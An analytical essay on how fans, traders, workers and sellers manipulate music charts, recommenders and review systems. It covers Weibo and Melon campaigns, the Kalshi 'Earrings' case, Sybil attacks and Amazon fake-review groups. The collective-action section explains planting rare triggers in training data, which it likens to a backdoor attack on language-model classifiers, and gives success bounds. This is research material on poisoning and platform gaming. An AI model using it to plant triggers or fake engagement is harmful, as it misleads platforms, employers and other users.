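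The organisers' main motive was to help the star's career. They believed that brands, reality shows and televised galas choose performers partly by their "data performance", meaning sales, votes and activity on social media. Fans who push a singer up a list are therefore trying to impress advertisers as well as the public. Xiao and colleagues' interviews are good evidence that fans hold this belief, but not that brands accept the numbers uncritically.

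### How fans test their theories

Organisers call their method "decoding" the algorithm. They collect instructions that other fan groups have published, try them, watch whether their star's posts rise, and revise the instructions. One organiser heard from a fan who worked at Sina, the company behind the social media site Weibo, that activity on the top post under a topic did most to make the topic trend. Her followers tried this, their topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the new instructions worked. This one success is weak evidence, because she had no comparison to show whether the topic would have trended anyway.

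Other theories have been less accurate. One rumour was that a video needed 100,000 plays within 24 hours, plus certain numbers of likes and comments, to reach the trending list on the video site BiliBili. Some videos reached the list with fewer plays, and others with more plays never appeared on it.

Acting on a wrong theory can even backfire. On Weibo, some fan clubs post many replies to favourable comments to push those comments higher. Organisers believe this helps only if the replying accounts have paid memberships and have recently interacted often with the original poster. They think Weibo may otherwise treat the replies as bot activity and move them to the bottom. Chinese fan groups for Korean stars, which are smaller and easier to manage, let only qualifying members use the tactic, while organisers for Chinese celebrities tell everyone to avoid it.

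These fans act on what they believe about an algorithm, like the listeners in Cen and colleagues' music experiment. Xiao and colleagues found that often only the organisers could see improvements, which didn't show up in objective measures. Some of the fans' work may therefore have no effect.

### Getting thousands of people to take part

An ordinary fan has little reason to join a large campaign. One member told the researchers that the work was exhausting and wondered whether one user made any difference when other fans would do it anyway.

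Organisers respond by making the work easier. One noticed that BiliBili's website could loop a video unattended, while its phone app needed a click every 20 minutes, so she asked for plays in the morning, when members were at their work computers. Clubs circulate instructions as pictures, and some members use software that taps the screen for them.

Organisers also appeal to members' feelings, which fans call "guilt-tripping". They describe the star's past struggles, present isolation and bleak future if fans do nothing. Not everyone responds, but one organiser said that clubs also consider members' participation when they distribute benefits such as priority access to concert tickets. A fan may then take part even if she doubts that her own plays matter.

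### Changes at Weibo and Melon

In December 2020 Weibo created a separate trending list for entertainment. Xiao and colleagues report that fans had repeatedly manipulated the main list, and that Weibo wanted to stop celebrity topics from crowding out public news. A separate list limits the harm to other users, because fans compete mainly with one another for places on it and are less likely to displace a report about an earthquake. But it doesn't remove the reason to campaign. The study began after the change, and organisers were still experimenting with trending topics, so they evidently still thought a place was worth having.

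In 2020, the Korean streaming service Melon announced that it would replace its hourly chart with one covering 24 hours, and count only one play per person per song in that period. Buaeri reports in *Melon Takes Action Against 'Eumwon Sajegi', Removes Real-Time Chart* that Melon also planned to stop displaying rank numbers so that users would be less absorbed in the competition.

Suppose 1,000 fans each play a song 50 times a day. Without a limit, they count as much as 50,000 people who each play it once. Under Melon's rule they count as 1,000, and they can raise that number only by recruiting more people or opening more accounts.

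A limit on repeat plays doesn't stop people from streaming a song on mute, so Melon stopped counting songs played at zero volume from 1 October 2023, according to Soompi's *Melon Announces Muted Streams Will No Longer Count Towards Its Charts*. Circle Chart, which combines data from several services, announced a similar rule in August 2023. Cho reports in *Circle Chart to stop adding muted streams to listen count* that muted plays made up 7% of all weekly streams. The share was probably higher for singers with organised fans, but some muted plays may have come from people who had turned the sound down for other reasons.

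Commenters immediately suggested a way around Melon's rule against counting muted streams. *Streams with muted sound will no longer count on Melon* (Susan-Han, 2023) quotes users who advised others to plug in headphones. The volume is then above zero, even if nobody is listening.

The Eurovision Song Contest also limits each viewer's votes, but it allows more than one, and viewers cannot vote for their own country. The limit restrains the most devoted supporters, but organised voters keep an advantage because they are more likely to use every vote on one song. If the maximum were ten, 1,000 campaigners could cast as many votes as 10,000 viewers who voted once. Melon's limit of one removes that advantage, but also discards honest information about how much people like a song. As a second safeguard, Eurovision combines the public's points with points from professional juries.

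Any limit per person requires recognising when the same person returns. Some fans in Xiao and colleagues' study believed that YouTube counts at most three to five views of a video per day from a logged-in user. International fan groups advised members to stay logged in so that every view would count. Chinese fans, who often watched more than five times a day, preferred to log out. The fans may be wrong about how YouTube counts views, but logging out is an obvious response to a per-account limit.

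### Why Billboard changed its weights

Billboard said its 2026 changes to stream weights reflected growing streaming revenue and changes in consumer behaviour, MusicRadar reports. It attributed the 2027 changes to an annual revenue review. It did not present either set of changes as a measure against fan campaigns.

Revenue has influenced Billboard's album chart since it began including streams in 2014. WNYC's *Commerce Vs. Consumption* explains that the chart originally counted 1,500 streams as one album to approximate what the industry earned from streams and album sales. In 2018, Billboard began giving subscriber streams more weight than free ones because they bring in more money.

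| Album chart rules from | Subscriber streams per unit | Ad-supported streams per unit | Units from a million ad-supported streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 667 |
| 2018 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 267 |
| January 2026 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 400 |
| January 2027 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 667 |

A million ad-supported streams make 400 album units under the 2026 weights, at 2,500 streams per unit, and about 667 under the 2027 weights, at 1,500 per unit. This change can reverse a ranking even if nobody listens differently. Suppose one album has 10 million subscriber streams and 15 million ad-supported streams, while another has 16 million and 3 million. With subscriber streams counted at 1,000 per unit in both years, the second album leads by 17,200 units to 16,000 under the 2026 weights, but the first leads by 20,000 to 18,000 under the 2027 weights.

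YouTube, which has a large free audience, wanted all streams to count equally. It thought Billboard's 2026 change was too small and stopped supplying its data that January. Jimmy Iovine of Apple had argued the opposite in 2017, saying that people who pay for subscriptions should have an advantage (Music Business Worldwide, *Billboard just made ‘free’ streams worth more on its US charts*, 2025). Each company would benefit commercially from the rule it favoured. The disagreement is also about what the chart should measure, since a count of listening and an estimate of revenue need different weights.

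YouTube's data will return with the charts dated 16 January 2027, when the new weights take effect. Stereogum's *YouTube Streams Will Once Again Count Toward Billboard Charts* (2026) says Billboard "relented", while Houghton's *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts,YouTube Returns* (2026) gives Billboard's own explanation, the revenue review, and both accounts could be true.

The changes also alter the best advice for a campaign. If streams from a free trial count as subscriber streams, as the p1source guide assumes, a fan who switched from a free service to a trial in 2025 tripled the value of each play on the album chart. The multiple fell to 2.5 in 2026 and will fall to 1.5 in 2027. Professional marketers make similar calculations. When YouTube withdrew, Hypebot (2026) advised musicians who wanted a high chart position to direct fans to paid services and consider spending less on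 music videos.

### "Earrings" and the prediction market

A betting market can give people with no interest in a singer a reason to manipulate a chart. In June 2026, Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" had been in the top five of Spotify's daily US chart for weeks. Music Business Worldwide (2026) reports that the song's plays then rose by about 70% in one day, taking it to number one on 29 June. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, and the song dropped to fourth.

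Suspicion fell on traders at Kalshi, a prediction market. Such markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, typically $1, if an event happens, so a contract costs about 2.5 cents when traders think the event has a 2.5% chance. A week before the jump, traders gave "Earrings" roughly that chance of finishing June at number one (The Next Web, 2026).

In an invented example, a trader buys 100,000 contracts at that price for $2,500. He then spends $10,000 on fake plays, which raise the song's chance of winning to 50%. His expected profit is

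0.5 × $100,000 − $2,500 − $10,000 = $37,500.

At 2.5 cents a contract, the return would be 40 times the stake. A real trader would make less, because buying so many contracts pushes up the price. The Next Web estimates a return of around 20 times, which would fit an average price of 5 cents.

Unlike a fan, someone who bets on a song's rank in a prediction market doesn't need to care about the singer. He can choose any song whose contracts are cheap and whose rank looks easy to move, and he can increase his stake by buying more contracts. Spotify says it doesn't pay royalties on manipulated streams. This discourages people from faking plays to collect royalties, but it doesn't affect a bettor, whose winnings come from the prediction market.

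The case against the traders is incomplete. Caleb Davies, who studies Spotify's figures to place his own bets, reported the suspicious jump. Gil (2026), in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, quotes his estimate that there was a 1 in 77 octillion chance of such a jump happening randomly. That figure assumes that daily changes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, but songs sometimes go viral, so large jumps are probably much more common than the curve implies. Spotify's finding that bots were involved is better evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't show who was responsible. According to VICE's *Spotify and Kalshi Under Fire for Allegedly Tampering With Spotify’s Charts*, nobody has confirmed that traders deployed the bots. There is also no suggestion that Todd or his team took part.

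The streams were removed too late to protect other traders, because Kalshi had already used the inflated figures to settle a market on June's most-streamed song, which had attracted about $3 million in trading. Someone who manipulates a chart to win a bet only needs the false figures to last until the market pays out. Spotify planned to add checks before publishing its charts, according to a source quoted by The Hollywood Reporter. Kalshi could also wait for corrected figures before paying out.

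Three weeks before the jump, Kalshi announced that it was scoring markets for their risk of manipulation and insider trading (PYMNTS, *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*). It later told Fortune (2026) that it had begun aggressively referring suspected misconduct to federal authorities. Bettors face the same temptation outside music. Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) reports that French authorities investigated whether someone tampered with a weather device at a Paris airport to win a bet on the temperature.

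### Loyal fans, bought plays and bots

In Billboard's formula, a "paid stream" is a play by someone with a subscription. In discussions of fraud, the term can mean a play that somebody bought to raise a song's count, whether by paying people to play the song or by using bots. Paid adverts are a separate case, in which someone may watch without having chosen the song. YouTube stopped counting views of these adverts in its music charts because it wanted to rank artists by "organic plays".

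Fans object to being grouped with bots. One organiser in Xiao and colleagues' study said that members work "purely out of love", without financial reward, and that every like, share and comment comes from a real person's affection. This is a fair defence of someone who repeatedly plays a favourite song, because she does like it and a chart of total plays should include hers. The chart would mislead only readers who mistake the number of plays for the number of listeners.

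A fan's plays can still be strategic misreports. Under the baseline used for recommendations, a sincere listener plays a song as often as she enjoys it. If she would have stopped after three plays but continued to 50 to help the singer, the last 47 are strategic. Chart companies can't tell which plays are strategic, so they have reason to set limits that apply regardless of motive.

The defence is weaker when nobody listens, and weaker still when one fan pretends to be several. On Weibo's drama rating platform, users can normally make only one reservation for an upcoming series, and the total serves as a measure of public interest. Fans of the actor Xiao Zhan circulated instructions for opening extra accounts so they could reserve his new drama more than once. The extra reservations reflected real enthusiasm but overstated how many people were interested.

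Not all members take part purely out of love. One compared the pressure to emotional coercion, and the promise of priority tickets gives others an incentive. If a fan leaves a song playing all night to improve her chance of a concert ticket, those plays are poor evidence of how much she likes the song, even if she adores the singer.

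## Coordinated data contributions against a learning algorithm

Music fans who organise a chart campaign often know how the chart counts plays and sales. Many other systems have no published formula to exploit, because an algorithm learns the rules from users' data. A group of users can still influence such an algorithm by coordinating changes to the data they supply. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. One user's signals can shape her own recommendations, but her data are too small a share of the total to change how the algorithm treats everyone else.

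### How a group plants a signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). Suppose a freelancing site trains software called a classifier to read résumés and tag each one with a skill. Each training example is the text of a résumé, x, and its tag, y.

A share α of the users form a group. Each member makes a small edit to her résumé, such as adding an unusual symbol, and changes her tag to one the group has chosen, y*. The company then trains its classifier, f, on a mixture of edited and ordinary résumés. If g(x) is a résumé with the symbol added, the group's success is

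S(α) = the probability that f(g(x)) = y*,

where x is an ordinary résumé picked at random. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal. If it works, a freelancer who adds the symbol gets the tag "database administrator" whatever the rest of her résumé says.

They prove a lower bound on success:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × Δ × ξ − ε ÷ (1 − ε)

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the rarity of the signal: at most this share of ordinary résumés already carry it.
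- Δ is how strongly the ordinary data favour some other tag. For a résumé with the signal, it is the gap between the probability of the likeliest tag and the probability of y*, taken where that gap is largest. It can't exceed 1.
- ε is how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. The classifier would be optimal for some data set that differs from the real one by at most ε, so a perfect classifier has an ε of 0.

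### Why rarity matters more than size

Suppose the site has 100,000 résumés and the group has 1,000 members, so α is 0.01. Suppose also that Δ is 1, the worst case for the group, and that the classifier is perfect.

| Ordinary résumés that carry the signal | Number of them | Guaranteed success for a 1% group | Guaranteed success for a 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 1% | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 90.1% | 95.1% |
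| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The classifier learns what the symbol means from the résumés that contain it. If the symbol is rare, the group's 1,000 résumés outnumber the 10 others, but if it is common, 990 ordinary résumés have other tags and nearly cancel the group's effect.

In the formula, making the signal ten times rarer helps about as much as making the group ten times larger. Rarity matters more in practice because members can easily pick a rarer symbol, while recruiting another 9,000 people is hard.

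The bound is a guaranteed minimum, so a group with a common signal may do much better than 1%. A worse classifier lowers that minimum. With an ε of 0.05, each figure in the table falls by about 5 percentage points.

Changing one's tag to a skill one doesn't have is plainly a false report. Hardt and colleagues also analyse a more honest plan, in which only members who really have the target skill add the symbol and nobody changes a tag. Its guarantee depends on p, the lowest probability of the target tag for any résumé:

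S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p) ÷ (p × α)) × ξ − ε ÷ (1 − ε)

For the 1% group whose signal appears in 1 in 10,000 résumés, this gives 91% when p is 0.1 but only 1% when p is 0.01. The group has trouble if some résumés make the target skill look very unlikely, because true tags alone may not outweigh that evidence.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested both plans on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They used 25,000 to train a language model that predicts up to ten IT skills. Their signal was a small dash after every 20 words. They trained the model more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes, then added the dashes to résumés that were not used in training and counted how often the model predicted the target skill.

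When members changed both text and tag, the group consistently controlled the prediction with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Changing only the text required about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or about 1% of the whole data set for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the model included the target skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

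The spacing of the dashes made little difference, which fits the theory because the symbol was unique either way. Randomising a small share of the tags made the text-only plan much better at controlling the top prediction. This also fits the theory, since random tags raise p.

These results apply only to résumés that carry the signal, so a freelancer who doesn't know about the dashes gets no benefit from the group's work. The researchers made the edits themselves, so the experiment shows how many résumés a group needs but not whether anyone could recruit their owners.

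### One song in the right place

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated a milder campaign in which fans add one new song to their playlists. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to suggest the next songs in a playlist. They trained it on playlists from a set of one million made by American Spotify users between 2010 and 2017. The groups of fans controlled between 10 and 20,000 playlists and added the song once to each.

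Their measure, amplification, is the share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the group edited. A value of 1 means the model recommends the song in proportion to how often it appears in the training data.

| Where fans put the song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% of playlists | 0.2% of playlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed position in every playlist | 0 | 0–0.02 | 0–0.07 |
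| A random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Right after the playlist's least popular song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

Placement matters because the model learns which songs tend to follow which, and recommends only the top few. A song that occasionally follows many different tracks may never rank high enough to be recommended. But nearly half of the songs in the collection appear in only one playlist, and if few songs follow an obscure track, one fan placing the new song after it can be enough to make the new song the most likely to come next. A rare symbol on a résumé gives the same advantage.

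The highest amplification was about 25, achieved by a group with 0.025% of the playlists. That was some 40 times the amplification of an average song equally common in the training data, but the model still recommended the song for only about 0.6% of playlists (25 × 0.025%). Larger groups did better by placing the song directly before popular ones. With 2% of the playlists, they achieved an amplification of 10, so the model recommended the song for about a fifth of all playlists.

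To find the least popular song in each playlist, fans need to know how popular each song is across the whole site. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated this from the play counts that Spotify displayed in 2024. Although these counts were years newer than the playlists in the training data, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

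Other musicians lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song that suited the playlist, and no competing artist suffered disproportionately. Fans who add a song they like are hardly making a false report, although placing it after an obscure track suggests a connection between the two songs that the fans may not hear.

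### Members' mistakes and rival groups

Members of real groups sometimes misread instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with groups in which some people inserted the wrong character or put it in the wrong places. When a group had 0.5% of the résumés and its members made mistakes in both the character and the tag, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% at high error rates.

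Karan and colleagues trained on 20,000 résumés. A group with 0.25% of the résumés and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than a group twice as large with 40% making mistakes. The smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and 5 wrong ones, while the larger had about 60 correct and 40 wrong. The larger group did worse despite having more correct résumés, so its mistakes apparently did harm rather than just wasting effort.

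Mistakes in the text alone were much less damaging and barely affected large groups. Misplacing the right character also did less harm than using the wrong one. An organiser should therefore prioritise making sure members get the tag and the character right, even if that means recruiting fewer people.

Karan and colleagues treat a rival group in the same way as a group's own mistakes, as a second source of altered data. With a perfect classifier and the worst-case Δ of 1, their guarantee for the first group becomes

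S ≥ 1 − (α₂ ÷ α₁) × q − ((1 − α₁ − α₂) ÷ α₁) × ξ,

where α₁ and α₂ are the two groups' shares and q is the share of the second group's data that carries the first group's signal. Suppose each group has 1% of the data, they want different tags, and the first group's signal appears in 1 in 10,000 ordinary résumés. The guarantee is 99% if the rivals never use that signal and 89% if a tenth of their résumés contain it. If all of them do, there is no guarantee at all.

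Simulations in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) fit this pattern. According to Karan and colleagues' summary, two groups became much less successful when they used the same character to pursue different tags. In one case, groups using different characters also ruined each other's chances, possibly because the model treated those characters as similar.

Groups that want the same result don't have this problem. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to any number of groups, and the extended bound's penalty for overlapping signals counts only groups with a different target. In the paper's example, a city uses residents' forum posts to decide whether each neighbourhood needs trees, cooler roofs or cooling centres. Associations that all want trees can use the same wording without penalty,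 while those with different demands should choose distinct wording.

### What the group knows and how the company trains

The original bound assumes that the company has enough data to know the whole population. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) considers limited data and finds that a group's success depends on its absolute size as well as its share. Large platforms may therefore be more vulnerable, because 1% of their users is a larger group.

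A larger group can learn more from its members' pooled data before it acts. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, use a standard margin of error for estimating a share from k records:

√(ln(1 ÷ γ) ÷ 2k)

Here γ is the accepted chance that the estimate is too low by more than the margin. With a γ of 5%, the margin is about 12 percentage points for a group with 100 records and 1.2 points for one with 10,000. Even if each group makes up 1% of its platform, only the larger one can estimate with much precision how common a signal already is. That precision matters because, as *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* points out, members may run risks when they alter their data and need to know beforehand whether doing so is likely to work.

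A group can also use Battiloro and colleagues' 2026 framework to calculate a guarantee when it knows little about other groups' plans, by assuming the worst case. The guarantees held for classifiers trained on artificial data and on US Census data that the researchers had edited.

In both the résumé and the playlist experiments, groups also had less success when the model received less training, because it then fitted everyone's data less closely, including theirs. A company could train its model less to protect itself, but the model would be worse.

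Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model, involves a similar trade-off. Battiloro and colleagues cite *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) as finding that such training can impede collective action, so protecting users' privacy may also reduce their power over the company.

### Data strikes and data given to a rival

Users can also stop supplying data, which is called a data strike, or give their data to a competitor. *Data Leverage*, a 2021 paper by Vincent, Li and colleagues on which Hardt and colleagues build, groups these tactics with altering data. Data leverage is the power users have over a company because its systems depend on data they can withhold, alter or redirect. Users on a data strike change the result by staying silent rather than by misreporting, like a dissatisfied buyer who leaves no rating.

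A rule of thumb from statistics suggests why a strike needs far more people than a planted signal. The error of an estimate from a random sample shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Suppose a large company has data from a million users and a small rival has data from 10,000 other people:

| Share of the large company's users who take part | Rise in the large company's error if they strike | Fall in the rival's error if they give it their data |
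|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 10% | 5% | 70% |
| 30% | 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 41% | 86% |

These figures come from arithmetic, not from measurements of real recommenders, but they show why a large company might barely notice the loss of 10,000 people's data while a small competitor would benefit a lot from receiving it. Users can do both by withdrawing their data from one company and giving it to the other.

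The rule assumes the strikers are typical users. If every jazz fan on a music site went on strike, jazz recommendations would get much worse, but the site's average error might hardly change. A strike is weaker if the company can keep training on data it collected earlier.

### Drivers who decline low offers

Delivery drivers influence the platform mainly by accepting or declining jobs. In the #DeclineNow campaign, DoorDash drivers urged one another to decline low offers to force the company to pay more. A driver who would normally take a $5 job but declines it to raise later offers is acting strategically, like a listener who skips a song she enjoys.

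The campaign inspired a mathematical model of drivers and delivery platforms. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of how predictions affect the people they are about, describes raising prices on ride-hailing platforms as one use of collective strategies. But drivers can't rely on the advantage that lets 125 résumés steer a classifier, because low offers are common and the platform can pass a declined job to someone else.

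Suppose the algorithm offers a job to up to five nearby drivers. If half of all drivers have joined the campaign, the chance that all five decline is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If 90% have joined, it is 59%. Under these assumptions, a campaign needs most of the drivers in an area to join, although it could start in one neighbourhood at a busy hour.

Each driver is also tempted to let others make the sacrifice. Hardt and colleagues express this with a simple condition. Let S be the benefit of the campaign to a member, c the cost of taking part, and γ the share of the benefit that non-members get anyway. Joining is worthwhile only if

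S − c > γ × S, or equivalently S > c ÷ (1 − γ).

If a driver loses $1 an hour by declining jobs and non-members get 80% of the benefit, she gains by joining only if the campaign raises pay by more than $5 an hour. If non-members get only 25%, the threshold falls to $1.33. Organisers can lower the non-members' share, γ, by reserving benefits for participants, as fan clubs do with priority access to concert tickets. Hardt and colleagues add that once a group is large enough to pass the threshold, everyone has reason to join. An outside backer such as a union could therefore pay the early members' costs until the campaign sustains itself.

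A planted signal has less of a free-rider problem at first, because it benefits only people who know the symbol. But a freelancer who hears about the symbol after the company has trained its model can use it without having contributed. The group therefore has to explain its signal clearly to every member while keeping it secret from outsiders as well as from the company, which gets harder as the group grows.

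If the company discovers the symbol, it can delete it from every résumé before training. A rare symbol is the easiest to plant, but it may also be the easiest to notice when hundreds of résumés suddenly contain it. A delivery platform can respond in other ways, such as by offering bonuses to drivers who accept most offers. Hardt and colleagues' bound doesn't account for these countermeasures because it assumes that the company trains on whatever data it receives.

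Workers coordinate in practice. Hardt and colleagues cite research on freelancers on the labour platform Upwork who cooperate, sometimes with their clients, to feed its algorithm favourable data, and on drivers who use bots or several phone apps. They also quote a warning that a dispersed workforce is hard to organise and that companies have the power to resist. These cases are good evidence that workers try to influence algorithms, but they don't show how much pay rises as a result. The success rates for résumés and playlists come from simulations in which the group had already formed, so they are a poor guide to what a real campaign would achieve.

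### When the platform benefits too

Some campaigns aim to improve what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, readers have organised to boost marginalised authors whose books they believe the algorithm suppresses.

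Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that has too little information to learn everyone's taste, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in its data. In a simplified example, 100 mainstream readers each rate a popular book 1, 16 other readers each rate a niche book 1, and all other ratings are 0. Here, the strength of a pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the number of readers who share it, so it is 10 for the popular book and 4 for the niche one. If the recommender discards every pattern weaker than 5, it loses the niche readers' preference and recommends the popular book to them too.

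Now 25 of the mainstream readers also rate the niche book 0.9, although they have no interest in it. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 5.4, so the software keeps it and can recommend the niche book to the people who want it. The 25 readers still get the popular book first, because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book 1.5, the software would have recommended it to them as well.

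In this model, the false ratings benefit the platform as well as the niche readers. A platform that wants accurate recommendations gets them, and one that wants as much activity as possible benefits because the campaigners interact with more content than they otherwise would. Fedorova and colleagues conclude that a platform may have no reason to prevent such campaigns, even when users intend them as protests against its algorithm. The benefit from extra activity is less convincing than the benefit from accuracy, since some of that activity comes from people who don't care what they are clicking on, and advertisers may not want to pay for it.

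Another test used records from the book site Goodreads to train a small language model to recommend young-adult books from 2015. The simulated group was 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books. Each added one of ten niche books to their shelf, along with older books by some of the same authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the niche readers the campaign was meant to help, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed. But a real campaign would be very unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers to help strangers, so the test is weak evidence that a group of realistic size could do the same.

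### Bargaining power or abuse?

Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial". Freelancers depend on algorithms they had no part in designing, and coordinating their data is one of the few ways they can push back. Battiloro and colleagues likewise present collective action as a complement to regulation and to companies' own safeguards, which they consider insufficient.

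Technically, though, planting a signal is very close to a backdoor attack, in which someone corrupts training data so that a hidden trigger later produces the output they want. The formula for success depends on the number of records, not the motive behind them. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that someone who controls many playlists could use their method for private gain, and that famous artists could use it to become even more dominant.

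The small size of a successful group is also a problem for the bargaining argument. A strike by most of a workforce is evidence of a widespread grievance. If fewer than 0.5% of résumés can redirect a classifier, success is not evidence that the other freelancers agree with the change, and it may harm some of them. When web developers plant a signal that gets them tagged as database administrators, employers find the wrong people and real administrators lose work.

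The playlist campaign is easier to defend, because each fan makes one small change to a playlist she owns and the harm to other artists is small and spread across many of them. Drivers who decline low offers also have a good case, since they give up income and need broad support to succeed. The relabelled résumés are much harder to justify, even if the freelancers have a fair complaint against the platform.

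A company can't determine these motives from its data, but if it can check who is behind each account, it can tell whether 125 altered résumés came from 125 freelancers or from one person with 125 accounts.

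## False accounts and paid reviews

One freelancer with 125 accounts could redirect the résumé classifier as effectively as 125 freelancers acting together. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person operates many accounts to be counted many times. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about networks of computers that share storage or calculations. Such networks keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single owner can corrupt it, but this fails if one owner runs all the machines.

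A seller who pays strangers for five-star reviews gets a similar result without opening any accounts. The reviewers all report what the seller wants, but a check for duplicate accounts won't catch them because they are real and distinct people.

### How extra accounts defeat the median

In the café example, where the opinions are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 stars, the rater who thinks the café deserves 4 can't move the median from 3 by changing her report. But if she opens two more accounts and gives 4 stars from each, the reports are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the median becomes 4. She gives her honest opinion each time, but the site counts her as three people.

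The median is strategyproof only if each person reports once. Wagman and Conitzer make the same point about majority votes between two options in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008). Nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, but anyone who can vote twice unnoticed may gain from the second vote. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from casting extra votes.

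### Conitzer's impossibility result

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every voting rule that is false-name-proof, treats all options alike and never gives anyone a reason to abstain. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one every voter prefers, or flips a coin between them if any voter disagrees.

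The idea of the proof is short when there are only two options, A and B. Let P(a, b) be the probability that A wins when A gets a votes and B gets b votes.

1. Voting must never hurt the voter, so another vote for A can't lower A's chance: P(a + 1, b) ≥ P(a, b).
2. Someone who has voted for A must not gain by voting for it again. Once A has a vote, another can't raise its chance: P(a + 2, b) ≤ P(a + 1, b).
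3. A's chance is therefore the same with 100 votes as with one: P(100, 1) = P(1, 1).
4. The rule treats both options alike, so P(1, 1) is ½, and so is P(100, 1).

An option with 100 supporters and one opponent wins only half the time.

This result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer also consider what happens if each one costs c, measured as a share of what the voter gains when their favourite wins. A vote can then add up to c to the chance of winning without making it profitable to cast extra ones. When both options have votes, their best rule gives the leading option a chance of

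½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of four guarantees a win. As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, and the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100%.

Groups can get around this rule by sharing the cost of extra votes, so a small obstacle, such as having to register another email address, may deter a lone voter from voting twice but do little to stop a fan club. Wagman and Conitzer designed another rule that resists such groups, but it is much less responsive to what voters want. If c is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two-thirds of the support, this second rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

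### Copying a whole network

Some systems rate an account by its links to others, such as who trusts it or has traded with it. A reputation measure is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and gives no account a special role. Traupman reports that Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that every symmetric measure is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

An attacker can exploit a symmetric measure by copying the whole network. If a site has 1,000 accounts, the attacker opens another 1,000 and links them to one another in the same pattern. Every original account now has a twin in an identical position, and a symmetric measure must give both the same score. The attacker therefore owns an account that ties for first place.

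Asymmetric measures can avoid this problem by calculating trust outwards from a chosen account. The copied network gains nothing if no one that account trusts has linked to it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman proved that some asymmetric measures are Sybil-proof.

### Buying reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2020), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups with around 16,000 members each. Sellers posted 568 requests a day in the average group. A typical deal worked like this:

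1. The seller posted a photo of the product and some search terms, but no link, to avoid detection by Amazon.
2. The reviewer found the product on Amazon and bought it at the normal price.
3. The reviewer posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos.
4. The seller refunded the price through PayPal.

For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. The products cost $33 on average, but the seller's expense was lower, because Amazon passes on most of what the reviewer paid. The seller lost the product, Amazon's fees and the cost of the PayPal transfer.

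He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 products on Amazon that research assistants had selected from the groups. After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Paid reviewers made some of those extra purchases, so the increase overstates how many real customers the sellers gained. The researchers got better evidence from a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews, and concluded that manipulated ratings have a large causal effect on sales.

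The data don't support the idea that fake reviews usually help good new products that nobody has tried yet, although in theory they could. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products listed for less than 60 days, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months later. Some angry buyers may have exaggerated to bring down an inflated average, but they would have had little reason to if the product had been as good as its rating.

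Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, compared with 23% for products with no observed recruitment of reviewers. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted only six, so sellers could gain extra sales long before Amazon removed the reviews.

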